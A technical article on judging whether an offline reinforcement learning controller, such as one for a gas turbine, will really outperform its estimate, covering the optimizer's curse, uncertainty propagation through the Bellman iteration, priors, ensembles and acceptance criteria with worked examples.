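# Quality assurance for reinforcement learning policies: using uncertainty to avoid deploying an inferior controller

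## Why a learned policy can be worse than its estimate, and what to demand of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with control. An algorithm derives a policy from records of how a system responded to earlier actions. The policy assigns an action to every state the system can be in or, if it is randomised, a probability to each of several actions. The system may be a turbine, a robot arm, a chemical reactor or a patient under treatment. Before the policy runs on the real system, an engineer has to judge whether it will perform as well as estimated. Often it will not, even if the programmer made no mistake, because the algorithm learns from limited data and then picks the policy that looks best.

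### A turbine as a decision process

The usual mathematical description of the task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s,a,s′) for that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still affects them.

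Gas turbines are a good example because learned controllers already run on some of them. The Gas Turbine Auto Tuner, described in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), tunes the inlet temperature and lowers emissions, and engineers have deployed it on four turbines. In such a process, the state is a set of sensor readings, the actions are changes to valves and fuel flows, and the reward is a number that rises with efficiency and falls with pollution. *DeepThermal* (2021), a controller for coal-burning power units, has a reward that combines combustion efficiency with the reduction of nitrogen oxides. Efficiency has a weight of 0.8 because it is the first priority at most plants. Cost functions separate from the reward represent the safety limits.

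The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. A policy π therefore has, from a start state s, the expected return

$$V^\pi(s)=E\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right].$$

The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected return when the controller takes action a now and follows the policy from the next step on. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

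$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

which splits the return into the reward of the next step and the discounted best value of wherever that step leads. An algorithm can start from any guess for Q, compute the right-hand side for every state and action, put the result back in and repeat, and the numbers settle on Q*. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q* in each state.

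An invented example that can be solved by hand is a turbine with two states, quiet and humming (pressure oscillations in the combustor). In the quiet state, the controller can hold the present fuel setting, which gives a reward of 1 and keeps the turbine quiet, or run a leaner mixture, which gives 1.2 but keeps the turbine quiet only with probability p. If humming starts, the controller needs one step with reward 0 to stop it. With γ = 0.9, always holding is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value V of running lean whenever the turbine is quiet satisfies V = 1.2 + 0.9[pV + (1 − p)·0.9V], so V = 1.2/(0.19 − 0.09p). Running lean is better than holding if p is above about 0.78.

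### The best policy for the wrong plant

The Bellman equation needs P and R, but the engineer has only logs. The algorithm estimates a model from the logs and then finds the best policy for that model. Suppose the true p is 0.7, so that lean running is worth 9.45 and holding is the better policy, but the logs contain only ten attempts at lean running. There is about a 38% chance that eight or more attempts will stay quiet, in which case the estimated model favours the lean policy. With nine quiet outcomes, the estimated value is 11.0, which is more than 1.5 too high and makes the lean policy look 10% better than the existing controller when it is actually worse. A hundred attempts would reduce the chance of choosing the wrong policy to about 5%.

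Schneegass, Udluft and Martinetz, of Siemens and the University of Lübeck, write in *Uncertainty Propagation for Quality Assurance in Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that a policy optimal for the estimators is generally not optimal for the real process, and may perform inadequately there. In industry, engineers can often do little about the data. The doctoral thesis behind that work, Schneegaß's *Steigerung der Informationseffizienz im Reinforcement-Learning* (2008), deals mostly with finite data sets from exploration that the learner could influence only to a limited degree.

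Such data are also uneven, because operators keep a turbine where it runs well. The logs hold thousands of steps from the middle of the operating range and a handful from its edges. Most edge states are undesirable on average, but when there are many of them, a few will almost always have produced a good reward by luck. Schneegass and his co-authors built an archery simulation to show the effect of these outliers. An archer moves the arrowhead over a target of 25 states and shoots. Hits are most likely from the middle, but the random exploration rarely reaches the border, and a lucky hit there yields a high estimated reward, so the learned policy goes to the border to shoot. With stochastic moves and 100 observations, ordinary learning reached an average reward of 0.14, compared with a theoretical optimum of 0.31. With 2,500 observations, it reached 0.27.

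The "max" in the Bellman equation makes this worse. At every successor state it selects the action with the highest estimate, even if the existing controller hardly ever took that action. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the overestimation to these selections: the value function extrapolates to an unfamiliar action, the error raises the Q-value, and the next iteration builds on the inflated value. The protection against this is data support, meaning how often the records contain the states and actions that the new policy would visit, and a large data set is a poor substitute for it.

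Experiments support this. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the learned value of the start state was too high on all tasks. On the simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG, an algorithm that makes no attempt to stay near the recorded behaviour, had the highest estimated values and the worst policies. In *NeoRL* (2021), a benchmark with small data sets from cautious controllers, only one of the algorithms compared (conservative Q-learning) beat both plain imitation and the policy that collected the data. Algorithms have improved since. The method of *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) has the best score on four of the seven data sets of the successor benchmark, NeoRL2, and the highest total. But these results are for algorithms across test problems, and an engineer with one plant and one data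 set still needs to assess a single policy.

### What choosing the highest estimate does to the estimate

If we choose the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate will be too high on average, even if the estimates for all the options are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions, and it applies in the same way to policies.

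Suppose an engineer compares ten policies, each with a true expected return of 10, and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54 (Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproducing figures from the original article), so the winner's estimate exceeds its true return by 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 on average, for an average estimate of 10.77. If the existing controller earns 10.4, that estimate suggests an improvement, but replacing the controller with any of the ten would lower the expected return. The average excess would be 0.28 with two candidates and about 0.93 with twenty. An engineer can easily have twenty candidates, since each training run with different settings produces one.

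Ben-Haim's proof that the effect never goes the other way on average takes one line. Let i be the policy with the highest estimate and j the policy that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_i - v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j ,$$

because j has the highest true value and i the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero when the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

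Ten equal policies are close to the worst case, and two things soften it. One is correlation. Estimates that come out of the same estimated model share many of its errors, and a shared error lifts all the candidates together without helping any one of them to win. In Smith and Winkler's example of two equal options whose estimates are each high or low with even odds, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent and 50% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. (The shared error itself does not go away, of course. It just no longer has a preferred direction.)

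The other is a real difference between the candidates. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their article, replaced figures that a faulty simulation had made too small. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as the article reported. It falls to 0.21 when the values lie two standard deviations apart and to 0.07 at three, where the truly best option is selected 98% of the time. The differences between industrial candidates may well be small on this scale. *DeepThermal* raised combustion efficiency by at most 0.31% to 0.52%, depending on the load, and estimates would have to be very precise to distinguish policies that differ by a fraction of that.

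*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the highest estimated value among the policies is biased upwards at any fixed sample size, even when each policy's estimator is unbiased, and that only an estimator deliberately biased downwards reduces this bias. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) adds that estimation errors can also put the policies in the wrong order, and recommends being conservative wherever a decision's value is uncertain.

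The other remedy is to score the policy on fresh data, which it has not learned from. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation* (2026), a benchmark study of policies that allocate a treatment to a limited number of units, compares ways of scoring a policy that came from the same data. The plain estimate overstated the deployed value. To avoid this, the study splits the data into parts and, for each part, learns a policy from the rest of the data and scores it on that part. However, the average of those scores measures the learning procedure rather than the value of the particular policy that the engineer would install, which has learned from all the data.

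### Uncertainty about the plant and variation between runs

In the two-state turbine, the engineer does not know p. This is parameter uncertainty, which is ignorance about the real system that more data would reduce. Even an engineer who knew that p is exactly 0.7 could not predict the return of the next run, because the turbine hums early in some runs and late in others. This inherent randomness remains no matter how much data the engineer collects. Schneegass and his co-authors describe parameter uncertainty as the randomness of drawing one decision process from a set of possible ones, as opposed to the randomness within the process drawn.

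Inherent randomness and parameter uncertainty interact. If a system is known to be deterministic, one observation of an action in a state is enough to know its outcome, and the noisier the system, the more observations it takes to estimate the probabilities accurately. The two are still easy to confuse. If an engineer simulates a policy a million times on the estimated model and averages the returns, the standard error will be tiny because the inherent randomness has averaged out, but all of the parameter uncertainty will remain. In the example with nine quiet outcomes out of ten, the million simulations would give 11.0 to several decimal places, while the average return on the real plant would be 9.45.

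Parameter uncertainty also affects the estimated value of a single policy, even without selection among policies. The value is a nonlinear function of the probabilities, so its average over the plausible probabilities differs from its value at the average probability. If p is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, the lean policy is worth 9.50 on average, slightly more than the 9.45 it is worth at p = 0.7. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents approximations by Mannor and colleagues for this bias and the accompanying variance, which the engineer can compute from the data up to higher-order terms.

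A policy can be poor on average, or it can be good on average and very occasionally wreck the machine. Suppose that policy A returns 10 in every run, while policy B returns 10.2 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and −100 in the remaining one. B's average is 10.09, so B is better by expected return, but even complete certainty about that average would not settle whether B is acceptable. Schneegass, Hans and Udluft make the same distinction in *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, where they strictly separate their treatment of statistical uncertainty from work by Heger and by Geibel on undesirable states, and from work by Mihatsch and Neuneier on inherent randomness. Guaranteed performance is a lower bound that the true expected return exceeds with a stated probability if the method's assumptions hold. Because it bounds an average, it gives no protection against the one run in a thousand unless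 the reward already contains a suitable penalty and the data contain enough of the failures.

### The acceptance criterion

An engineer should write down what a policy has to achieve before seeing any results, because of the selection effect. If someone tests twenty inferior policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. Adjusting the threshold or the confidence level after a near miss also makes it more likely that an inferior policy passes, but is harder to notice. The engineer also needs to define the purpose before ranking policies, because no ranking is right for all purposes. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) includes experiments in which ranking policies by estimated mean or by lower confidence bound is sometimes sub-optimal, depending on how the final choice is scored.

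The engineer first decides whether the criterion applies to average return, the probability of failure, or both. A failure probability needs a definition of failure that can be checked in a log file, such as an emergency shutdown within 24 hours of the start. If the criterion applies to both quantities, each needs its own bound. Two bounds that each hold with 97.5% confidence hold together with at least 95% confidence.

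How well the data support a policy also depends on the start state. A turbine policy may have plenty of data support for starts from full load on a cold day and almost none for starts from half load in summer. The engineer can require a good average over the usual mix of start states or a good result from every one of them. The second requirement is much stricter than it looks. If the errors are normal, a bound two standard deviations below the estimate holds with a probability of about 97.7% for one state. For ten states with independent errors, all ten bounds hold together with a probability of only about 79%. Real errors are correlated, and Schneegass and his co-authors note that a joint guarantee depends strongly on the covariances between states.

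The threshold can be an absolute requirement, such as an emission limit, or the performance of the existing controller. A policy can meet one and miss the other. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that practitioners often want a statistically significant improvement over the existing policy, and that a policy optimised only for its estimated value may fail to deliver one. Such a test depends on the uncertainty of the difference between the two policies' estimated values. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, because they rest on the same estimated model, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.71 if the errors were independent. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap ignores this correlation and loses the extra precision.

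The required confidence level should depend on the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let L be the loss from running an inferior policy and G the gain forgone by rejecting a good one. Accepting a policy is worthwhile if the probability that it is good exceeds L/(L + G). This threshold is 95% when L is 19 times G, and 97.7% when L is about 42 times G. Requiring 97.7% is hard to justify if a wrong policy only burns a little extra fuel until somebody notices, but it is probably too low a requirement if the policy can crack a turbine blade.

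A conventional statistical test at the 95% level limits how often an inferior policy passes, but it does not give the probability that an accepted policy is good. Suppose that one candidate in ten is better than the existing controller, and that the test passes 60% of the good ones and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, it passes 60 good policies and 45 inferior ones, so 43% of the accepted policies are inferior. To work out the probability that a particular policy is good, an engineer also needs a prior estimate of how often learned policies succeed, and the *NeoRL* result is a reason not to set that estimate too high.

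For the turbine, the finished criterion might be that, from each of three named load points, the policy's expected return exceeds the existing controller's and the chance of an emergency shutdown in a day's run is below one in a thousand. It would require 95% confidence that all of these conditions hold together.

### When the policy falls short

A policy that misses the criterion may still be good. If its estimate is 10.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the threshold is 10, the guaranteed performance at two standard deviations is 9.5, and the engineer does not know enough to tell whether the policy meets the threshold. Schneegass and his co-authors recommend collecting more observations when the guaranteed value at the start state is too low. As a rule of thumb, the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it to 0.25 takes about four times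 the data. The new data have to come from states and actions that the policy would visit. On a plant where each hour of experimentation costs money or risks damage, the improvement may not justify collecting more data.

The engineer can instead use the existing data to compute a more cautious policy. The certain-optimal policy gives up some estimated return to get the highest lower bound on performance at the chosen confidence level. That bound sometimes meets the threshold when the original policy's did not, but there may be too little data wherever an improvement is possible for any policy's bound to meet it.

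The existing controller then stays in use. Its performance is known from years of operation, and keeping it means forgoing the gain G that a good policy would have brought. The engineer has already had to estimate G to set the confidence level.

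## Computing how uncertain a policy's estimated value is

The guaranteed performance of a policy is its estimated value minus ξ standard deviations, so computing it requires the standard deviation σ. Engineers can't measure σ directly because they have only one plant and one data set. But the errors in an estimated model come from counting a limited number of transitions, and there are statistical formulas for the size of such errors. Schneegass and colleagues start from these formulas and use uncertainty propagation to calculate how the errors affect the Q-function. Laboratories use the same technique to work out how measurement errors affect a computed result.

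A plant with a single unknown number is enough to show the calculation. While the plant is running, the policy always takes action A. With probability p the plant keeps running and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it trips, earns nothing, and the run ends. With γ = 0.9, the value of the running state satisfies V = p(1 + 0.9V), so

$$V=\frac{p}{1-0.9p}.$$

The plant kept running in 45 of the 50 logged trials of action A, so the estimate of p is 0.9 and the estimated value is 4.74.

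### Errors in the estimated model

If the engineer uses the relative frequency p from n trials as the estimate, its variance is p(1 − p)/(n − 1). For action A this is 0.9 × 0.1/49, so the standard deviation is 0.043.

Most actions have more than two possible outcomes, and the errors of their probabilities are then linked. The probabilities add up to 1, so if one of them is too high, some of the others must be too low. A covariance matrix records this. Its diagonal holds the variances, and each other entry shows how two errors vary together. For the probabilities of successor states k and l after the same action in the same state,

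$$\mathrm{Cov}(P_k,P_l)=\frac{P_k(\delta_{kl}-P_l)}{n-1},$$

where δ is 1 if k and l are the same state and 0 otherwise. The average reward of a transition has a variance too, which is the variance of the observed rewards divided by the number of times the transition occurred, less one.

In the simplest version, the errors for different states and actions are independent. But Schneegass and colleagues allow any meaningful covariance matrix. An engineer who knows that a turbine behaves similarly at 80% and 82% load can express this in the matrix entries that link the two operating points.

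Relative frequencies can understate uncertainty when an event is missing from the log. Hans and Udluft (2009), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation for Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, point out that a transition observed twice in two attempts gets a standard deviation of zero. Likewise, after 50 successes in 50 trials of action A, the estimate of p is 1, the estimated value is 10, and the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. Reliable plants often produce such logs. If a plant trips once in 50 steps on average, 36% of 50-trial logs contain no trip.

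A prior distribution avoids this. The engineer states which transition probabilities are plausible before seeing any data, and Bayes' rule combines that belief with the counts. The convenient choice for probabilities that add up to 1 is the Dirichlet distribution, which works like a set of imaginary observations. The engineer assigns a number α_k to each successor state k, and the data add the real count n_k to it. If a_k = α_k + n_k and a is the sum of all the a_k, then the estimate of P_k is a_k/a, and

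$$\mathrm{Cov}(P_k,P_l)=\frac{a_k(\delta_{kl}\,a-a_l)}{a^2(a+1)}.$$

Setting α = 1 for both outcomes of action A makes every success probability p between 0 and 1 equally plausible before any trials. If 45 of 50 trials then succeed, the estimate of p is 46/52 = 0.885, with a standard deviation of 0.044. If all 50 succeed, the estimate is 0.981 with a standard deviation of 0.019, instead of the 1 and 0 that the observed frequency alone would give.

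Setting α to 1 works here because there are only two outcomes. In a problem with 100 states, it adds 100 imaginary observations for each action in each state. If the log contains five real observations of that action in that state, the prior makes up 95% of the estimate. This amounts to assuming that a small change to a fuel valve could move the turbine into any state. Setting α to 0 makes the estimate equal to the relative frequencies in the log. Hans and Udluft consider both settings unreasonable for most applications and recommend α = m/|S|, where |S| is the number of states and m is the number of different successors that an action typically has. With m = 5 and 100 states, α is 0.05 and the prior counts as much as five observations. An engineer can estimate m from the log.

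### Carrying the errors through the Bellman iteration

If the inputs x of a calculation f have small errors, the error of the result is approximately the error of each input multiplied by the derivative of f with respect to that input. For many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian matrix D collects all these derivatives, and the covariance of the result is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f)=D\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,D^{T}.$$

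One step of the Bellman iteration for a given policy π is such a calculation. It computes a new Q-function from the old one and from the estimated probabilities and rewards:

$$Q^{m}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{m-1}(s')\right],$$

where V(s′) is the average of Q(s′,a′) over the actions that the policy takes in s′. The derivatives are simple. With respect to the old Q(s′,a′) the derivative is γπ(a′|s′)P(s′|s,a), with respect to P(s′|s,a) it is R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′), and with respect to R(s,a,s′) it is P(s′|s,a).

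Schneegass and colleagues put Q, P and R into one long vector with a joint covariance matrix C. At the start, the entries for Q are zero, because the initial guess for Q is just a number that the engineer has chosen, and the entries for P and R hold the errors from the last section. The Jacobian is

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}D_{QQ}&D_{QP}&D_{QR}\\0&I&0\\0&0&I\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two lower rows leave P and R as they are, since the iteration does not change them. After every Bellman step, the algorithm also performs the update

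$$C:=D\,C\,D^{T}.$$

For action A, the first step from V = 0 gives V = 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.043. The second step gives 1.63 and 0.112, and the third gives 2.22 and 0.197. The uncertainty grows faster than the value because each further step adds another dependence on p to the one V already has. The value converges to 4.74 and the standard deviation to 1.19.

The proof that they always settle has two parts. The Q-function does not depend on C, so it converges as it would without the extra calculation, and D then stops changing too. From that point, repeated multiplication by D adds up a geometric series in D_QQ. The series has a finite sum because γ is below 1. The covariance of the final Q-function is

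$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q)=M\,G\,\mathrm{Cov}(P,R)\,G^{T}M^{T},\qquad M=(I-D_{QQ})^{-1},\quad G=(D_{QP}\;\;D_{QR}).$$

It depends on the errors of the estimated model and not on the initial guess for Q.

In the example, D_QP is 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 5.26. This is the value of surviving one step, made up of the reward of 1 and everything that can follow. M is 1/(1 − 0.81), which is also 5.26, and is the discounted number of steps in which the plant is expected to be running. An error in p affects the outcome in each of those steps. The standard deviation of the value is therefore 5.26 × 5.26 × 0.043 = 1.19, and the bound at ξ = 2 is

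$$4.74-2\times1.19=2.36.$$

With 50 trials, the engineer knows the success rate to within about four percentage points but can still guarantee only half of the estimated value.

This σ applies to the policy the engineer has evaluated. Choosing the action with the highest Q − ξσ in every state would produce a different policy, for which the bounds no longer hold. Finding the policy with the best bound requires a modified iteration that updates the policy, Q and σ together.

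### What a probability of 97.7% assumes

Schneegass and colleagues give a probability of 97.7% for ξ = 2, assuming Q is normally distributed. They need this assumption only for the probability, not to compute σ. If the engineer knows the mean and standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality still guarantees a probability of at least ξ²/(1 + ξ²), which is only 80% at ξ = 2. Reaching 97.7% this way requires ξ = 6.5. For action A, that puts the bound below zero, which is useless because no reward is negative.

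With only one unknown number, the exact answer is available for comparison. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution itself and not a normal approximation, gives 0.782 as the lower limit for p at 97.5% confidence. The value rises with p, so inserting this limit into the formula for V gives the limit for the value:

$$\frac{0.782}{1-0.9\times0.782}=2.64.$$

The propagated bound of 2.36 is too low by 0.28, the net effect of two larger errors that partly cancel. V curves upwards as a function of p, so the straight line that touches the curve at p = 0.9 lies below it everywhere else. At p = 0.814, two standard deviations below 0.9, the true formula gives 3.05, so linearisation alone lowers the bound by 0.69. But 0.814 is too high as a lower limit for p, because after 45 successes in 50 trials the uncertainty in p extends further below 0.9 than above it. Correcting this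 limit lowers the bound from 3.05 by 0.41, to 2.64.

The remaining error in this example is on the safe side, as it often will be when the main uncertainty is how long a plant survives, but an engineer cannot count on this elsewhere. To check, the engineer can draw many complete models from the posterior distribution (the prior updated by the data) and compute the value in each. Hans (2014) describes how to do this consistently in *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control*. The engineer fixes one policy, normally the best one for the average model, draws perhaps 1,000 models, evaluates that same policy in each, and reads the bound off the sorted values. Computing a new best policy for every model would be a mistake, because the values would then belong to different policies and would not show the uncertainty in any one policy's value.

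Sampling also corrects the central estimate. In Hans's example, which has three states and 13 observations, the preferred action in the start state has a value of 2.65 in the average model, but its average value over 1,000 sampled models is 1.23, with a standard deviation of 5.71. The difference is much too large to be sampling noise. It comes from the same nonlinearity as the small bias in the two-state turbine, and Hans regards the average over the models as the quantity the engineer wants. For action A with the uniform prior, the error is smaller and in the opposite direction. The average model gives 4.34, and the average over all plausible models is 4.54. Uncertainty propagation uses only the average model, so it has the same error, which grows as the amount of data decreases.

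Even a perfectly calculated σ depends on the assumptions behind the covariance matrix. The true p must stay the same from step to step and between the logged trials and the future run, but a worn bearing or a new fuel supplier can change it. The state must also contain everything that affects p. The bound applies to one policy and one start state chosen in advance. If the policy was selected as the best of twenty candidates learned from the same log, σ does not include the selection effect.

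### A cheaper approximation that can fail badly

The matrix C has a row for every Q-value, every transition probability and every reward, and the full method multiplies it out at every iteration. Hans and Udluft timed this on a benchmark in which a canoeist on a river earns more the closer he stays to a waterfall, and has to start again if he falls. On a 5 × 5 grid of positions, computing a policy took 5.6 seconds. On a 10 × 10 grid it took 1,100 seconds, and on a 20 × 20 grid it was no longer feasible. (If each action has few successors, most entries are zero and larger problems are possible. Schneegass and colleagues handled a turbine model with 1,296 states.)

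Their alternative is DUIPI, short for diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration. It stores only the variances and drops all covariances:

$$\sigma_Q^2(s,a):=\sum_{s'}\left[(\gamma P)^2\sigma_V^2(s')+(R+\gamma V(s'))^2\sigma_P^2+P^2\sigma_R^2\right],$$

where P, R and their variances refer to the transition from s to s′ under action a. The computing time now grows with the number of states and actions in the same way as for the ordinary Bellman iteration. The 10 × 10 river took 0.034 seconds and the 20 × 20 river 1.6 seconds. Hans and Udluft justify the omission by arguing that the correlations are small in many problems, because different actions in different states rarely lead to the same successor.

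Action A breaks this argument with just one state. Setting the variance equal on both sides of the update gives

$$\sigma^2=(0.9\times0.9)^2\sigma^2+5.26^2\times0.043^2,$$

so σ = 0.38 and the bound at ξ = 2 is 3.97. The correct standard deviation is three times larger. DUIPI treats the error in p at this step and the error in the value of the next state as independent, as if the plant had a new success probability, with a new error, at every step. Such errors would largely cancel over a run. In reality the same p applies every time, and if it is lower than the engineer thinks, it is lower in every step. In the full matrix, the covariance between Q and P carries this information.

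To see what a bound of 3.97 is worth, we can ask which p would produce it. The answer is 0.868, and a plant with that p would yield 45 or more successes in about a third of all 50-trial logs. The engineer reads 97.7% and has about 66%. For a plant that keeps returning to the same state, the correct standard deviation is larger than DUIPI's by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\gamma p}{1-\gamma p}},$$

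which is 3.1 here and 10 if γ and p are both 0.99. Industrial plants spend most of their time in a few operating states and run for a long time, so they are close to the worst case.

DUIPI can also overestimate uncertainty, because it ignores the negative covariances between the successors of one action along with all the other covariances. If an action leads to one of two states of equal value, errors in the two probabilities don't affect the action's value, because one probability gains what the other loses. DUIPI still adds a separate contribution for each. Since the method can err in either direction, an engineer cannot correct it with a safety factor. In the later *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Schneegass and colleagues acknowledge the underestimate for the RiverSwim benchmark, where many actions share a successor, and call the full matrix sounder in theory. When a problem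 has too many states for the full matrix, sampling models is the safer replacement. It requires one policy evaluation per model, keeps each model's p fixed throughout the run, and can run on as many processors as the engineer has.

### Assessing a policy without running it

Knowing σ lets us compare finished policies without running them. In *Agent self-assessment*, Hans, Duell and Udluft (2011) proposed judging a policy by both its value function and that function's uncertainty, and found that the value function alone can be misleading. Hans's thesis describes such experiments in full.

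The experiments covered three benchmarks. For each, Hans computed 25 policies, each from its own data set. He generated the data by random exploration, estimated a model from it and computed the best policy for that model. He then ranked the policies by two scores, the estimated value averaged over all states and the average of V − 3σ. Neither score required running the policies. To measure how good they really were, he ran each policy 100 times for 1,000 steps on the true system. He repeated the whole experiment 400 times, which makes 10,000 policies for each setting.

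In the archery simulation with 300 observations per data set, a policy picked at random had an average reward of 0.39. The policy with the highest estimated value averaged 0.43, and the one with the highest V − 3σ averaged 0.48. With 1,000 and 2,000 observations, ranking by estimated value got worse and selected poor policies, while ranking by V − 3σ stayed as good. The cause is again the lucky hits at the border of the target, since a larger data set contains more of them. At 2,000 observations, the estimated values of the best and worst policies lay in the same range, so no threshold on the estimated value could have separated them.

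The result was similar for the canoeist problem. Some logs happened to contain several visits to the edge of the waterfall without a fall. The policies learned from those logs tried to stay at the edge and had the highest estimated values. Choosing a policy at random was better than choosing the one with the highest estimate. Subtracting three standard deviations from each estimate again reversed the order, because the estimates for the edge were based on few observations.

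The third benchmark is a maze in which an agent collects a flag and carries it to a goal, and receives a large penalty if it slips into a trap. Selecting by V − 3σ tended to give good policies with 300 and 500 observations but poor ones with 1,000 and 2,000, though the tendency towards poor policies was weaker than when selecting by V alone. The best route goes the long way round the trap, but if the log contains no slip into the trap from the neighbouring square, the short route has a higher estimated value. Hans suggests a larger ξ for such cases, but notes that σ could then dominate the ranking when there is little data.

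His prior is probably part of the problem. He set α to 0.01, which amounts to assuming that a transition missing from the log is almost impossible. With 1,000 observations across 18 states, each action in each state has about 14 observations on average. If a slip never occurred in 14 attempts, its estimated probability under this prior is 0.07% with a standard deviation of 0.7%, so even three standard deviations above the estimate is only about 2%. The true probability is at least 5%. A method cannot subtract uncertainty that the prior has ruled out, and the events that matter most for safety are often missing from the log.

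These experiments test whether a score ranks policies correctly. An acceptance decision also needs the score's value to be accurate, because the engineer compares it with a threshold. If every σ were too small by a factor of three, the ranking would stay the same but the guarantee would no longer hold. Hans points out that someone with 25 data sets from a discrete system would usually do better to pool them and learn one policy. He sees the main use of self-assessment in systems with continuous states, where learning from the same data can produce a good policy in one run and a bad one in the next.

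### Neural networks

Sensor readings are continuous, so an engineer who wants to use a table has to divide their range into cells. Schneegass and colleagues, for example, divided a four-dimensional turbine state into 256, 625 or 1,296 cells. Hans notes that dividing the state this way generally violates the Markov property, because the next state depends on where in its cell the plant is. Smaller cells reduce that error but leave fewer observations in each. A neural network needs no cells, because it learns a smooth function and generalizes from one operating point to those nearby. But without cells there are no observation counts, so the formulas for the covariance matrix no longer apply.

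Schneegass and colleagues partly address this for a Q-function that is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as powers of the sensor readings. They propagate the errors of the observed successor states and rewards to the weights, but leave open how to obtain the covariance matrix of those observations. For general networks, engineers have other ways to represent what the data do not determine.

The most common method is an ensemble. The engineer trains several networks, each of which outputs a distribution over the next state. The width of that distribution represents the inherent randomness, and the disagreement between the networks represents the parameter uncertainty. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, trace this use of ensembles to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues and credit PETS, by Chua and colleagues, with bringing it to control problems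 with many dimensions. To get σ for a policy, the engineer simulates the policy many times in each network, averages the returns for each network separately, and takes the standard deviation of those averages. Each run must use the same network throughout. If the simulation switches to a random network at every step, the networks' errors cancel and σ comes out too small, for the same reason as in DUIPI.

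An ensemble can easily show no uncertainty if all its networks train on the same data. For example, if five networks learn the success probability of action A from the same 50 trials, 45 of them successful, and differ only in their random starting weights, the best fit for each is 0.9. After enough training all five agree, and σ is zero. If each network instead trains on its own random resample of the trials, their estimates scatter by about 0.042, close to the correct 0.043. In regions without data, the networks disagree even if they share the training set, but the size of the disagreement depends on how they extrapolate, which varies with the architecture and the length of training, and no theorem guarantees that it equals the true uncertainty.

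A small ensemble also gives an unreliable standard deviation. A standard deviation computed from five normally distributed values has a 95% probability of falling between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true one. At the lower end, a bound set two computed standard deviations below the estimate is only 0.7 true standard deviations below it. Five networks may be enough to steer a learning algorithm away from unfamiliar states, but they are too few to support a stated probability.

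A Bayesian neural network replaces the ensemble with a probability distribution over the network's weights w. The version with latent variables, which Depeweg and colleagues used to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, adds a random input z that takes a new value at every step. This input lets the network represent outcomes that a bell curve cannot. A valve may stick or move freely, for example, so that the same command leads to one of two quite different pressures and never to the average of the two. For the next state s′, the total variance splits into

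$$\mathrm{Var}(s')=E_w\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_z(s'|w)\right]+\mathrm{Var}_w\!\left(E_z[s'|w]\right).$$

The first term is inherent randomness and the second is parameter uncertainty. To compute the uncertainty of a policy's value, the engineer draws one set of weights, simulates many runs with fresh values of z at each step, and averages the returns. The engineer then repeats this with other sets of weights, and σ is the spread of the resulting averages.

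The exact distribution of the weights cannot be computed for a network of useful size, so the engineer must use an approximation, and common ones tend to be too narrow. A second problem remains however good the approximation is. If the log contains two different outcomes for nearly the same state and action, the difference could be due to z or to a real difference between the two states. With few data, both explanations fit, and the prior determines which one gets more weight. If the prior favours z, the network models the plant as noisy but well known, so σ is small and the bound is too high.

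### A Bellman equation for the variance

Simulating every network or every draw of the weights takes time, and a learning algorithm would need the result again after each change to the policy. A recursion similar to the Bellman equation would be quicker. O'Donoghue and colleagues, and later Zhou and colleagues, derived equations whose solution is an upper bound on the variance of the value. Luis and colleagues found one whose solution equals the variance:

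$$U(s)=\gamma^2u(s)+\gamma^2\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a|s)\,\bar p(s'|s,a)\,U(s').$$

Here U is the variance of the policy's value over all plausible models, p̄ is the average model, and u is the local uncertainty at state s. The variance of the next state's average value under p̄ contains both kinds of uncertainty, so u is that variance minus the inherent variance of the next state's value, averaged over the plausible models. The older equations subtract too little, so they overestimate u unless the system and policy are both deterministic or no parameter uncertainty remains.

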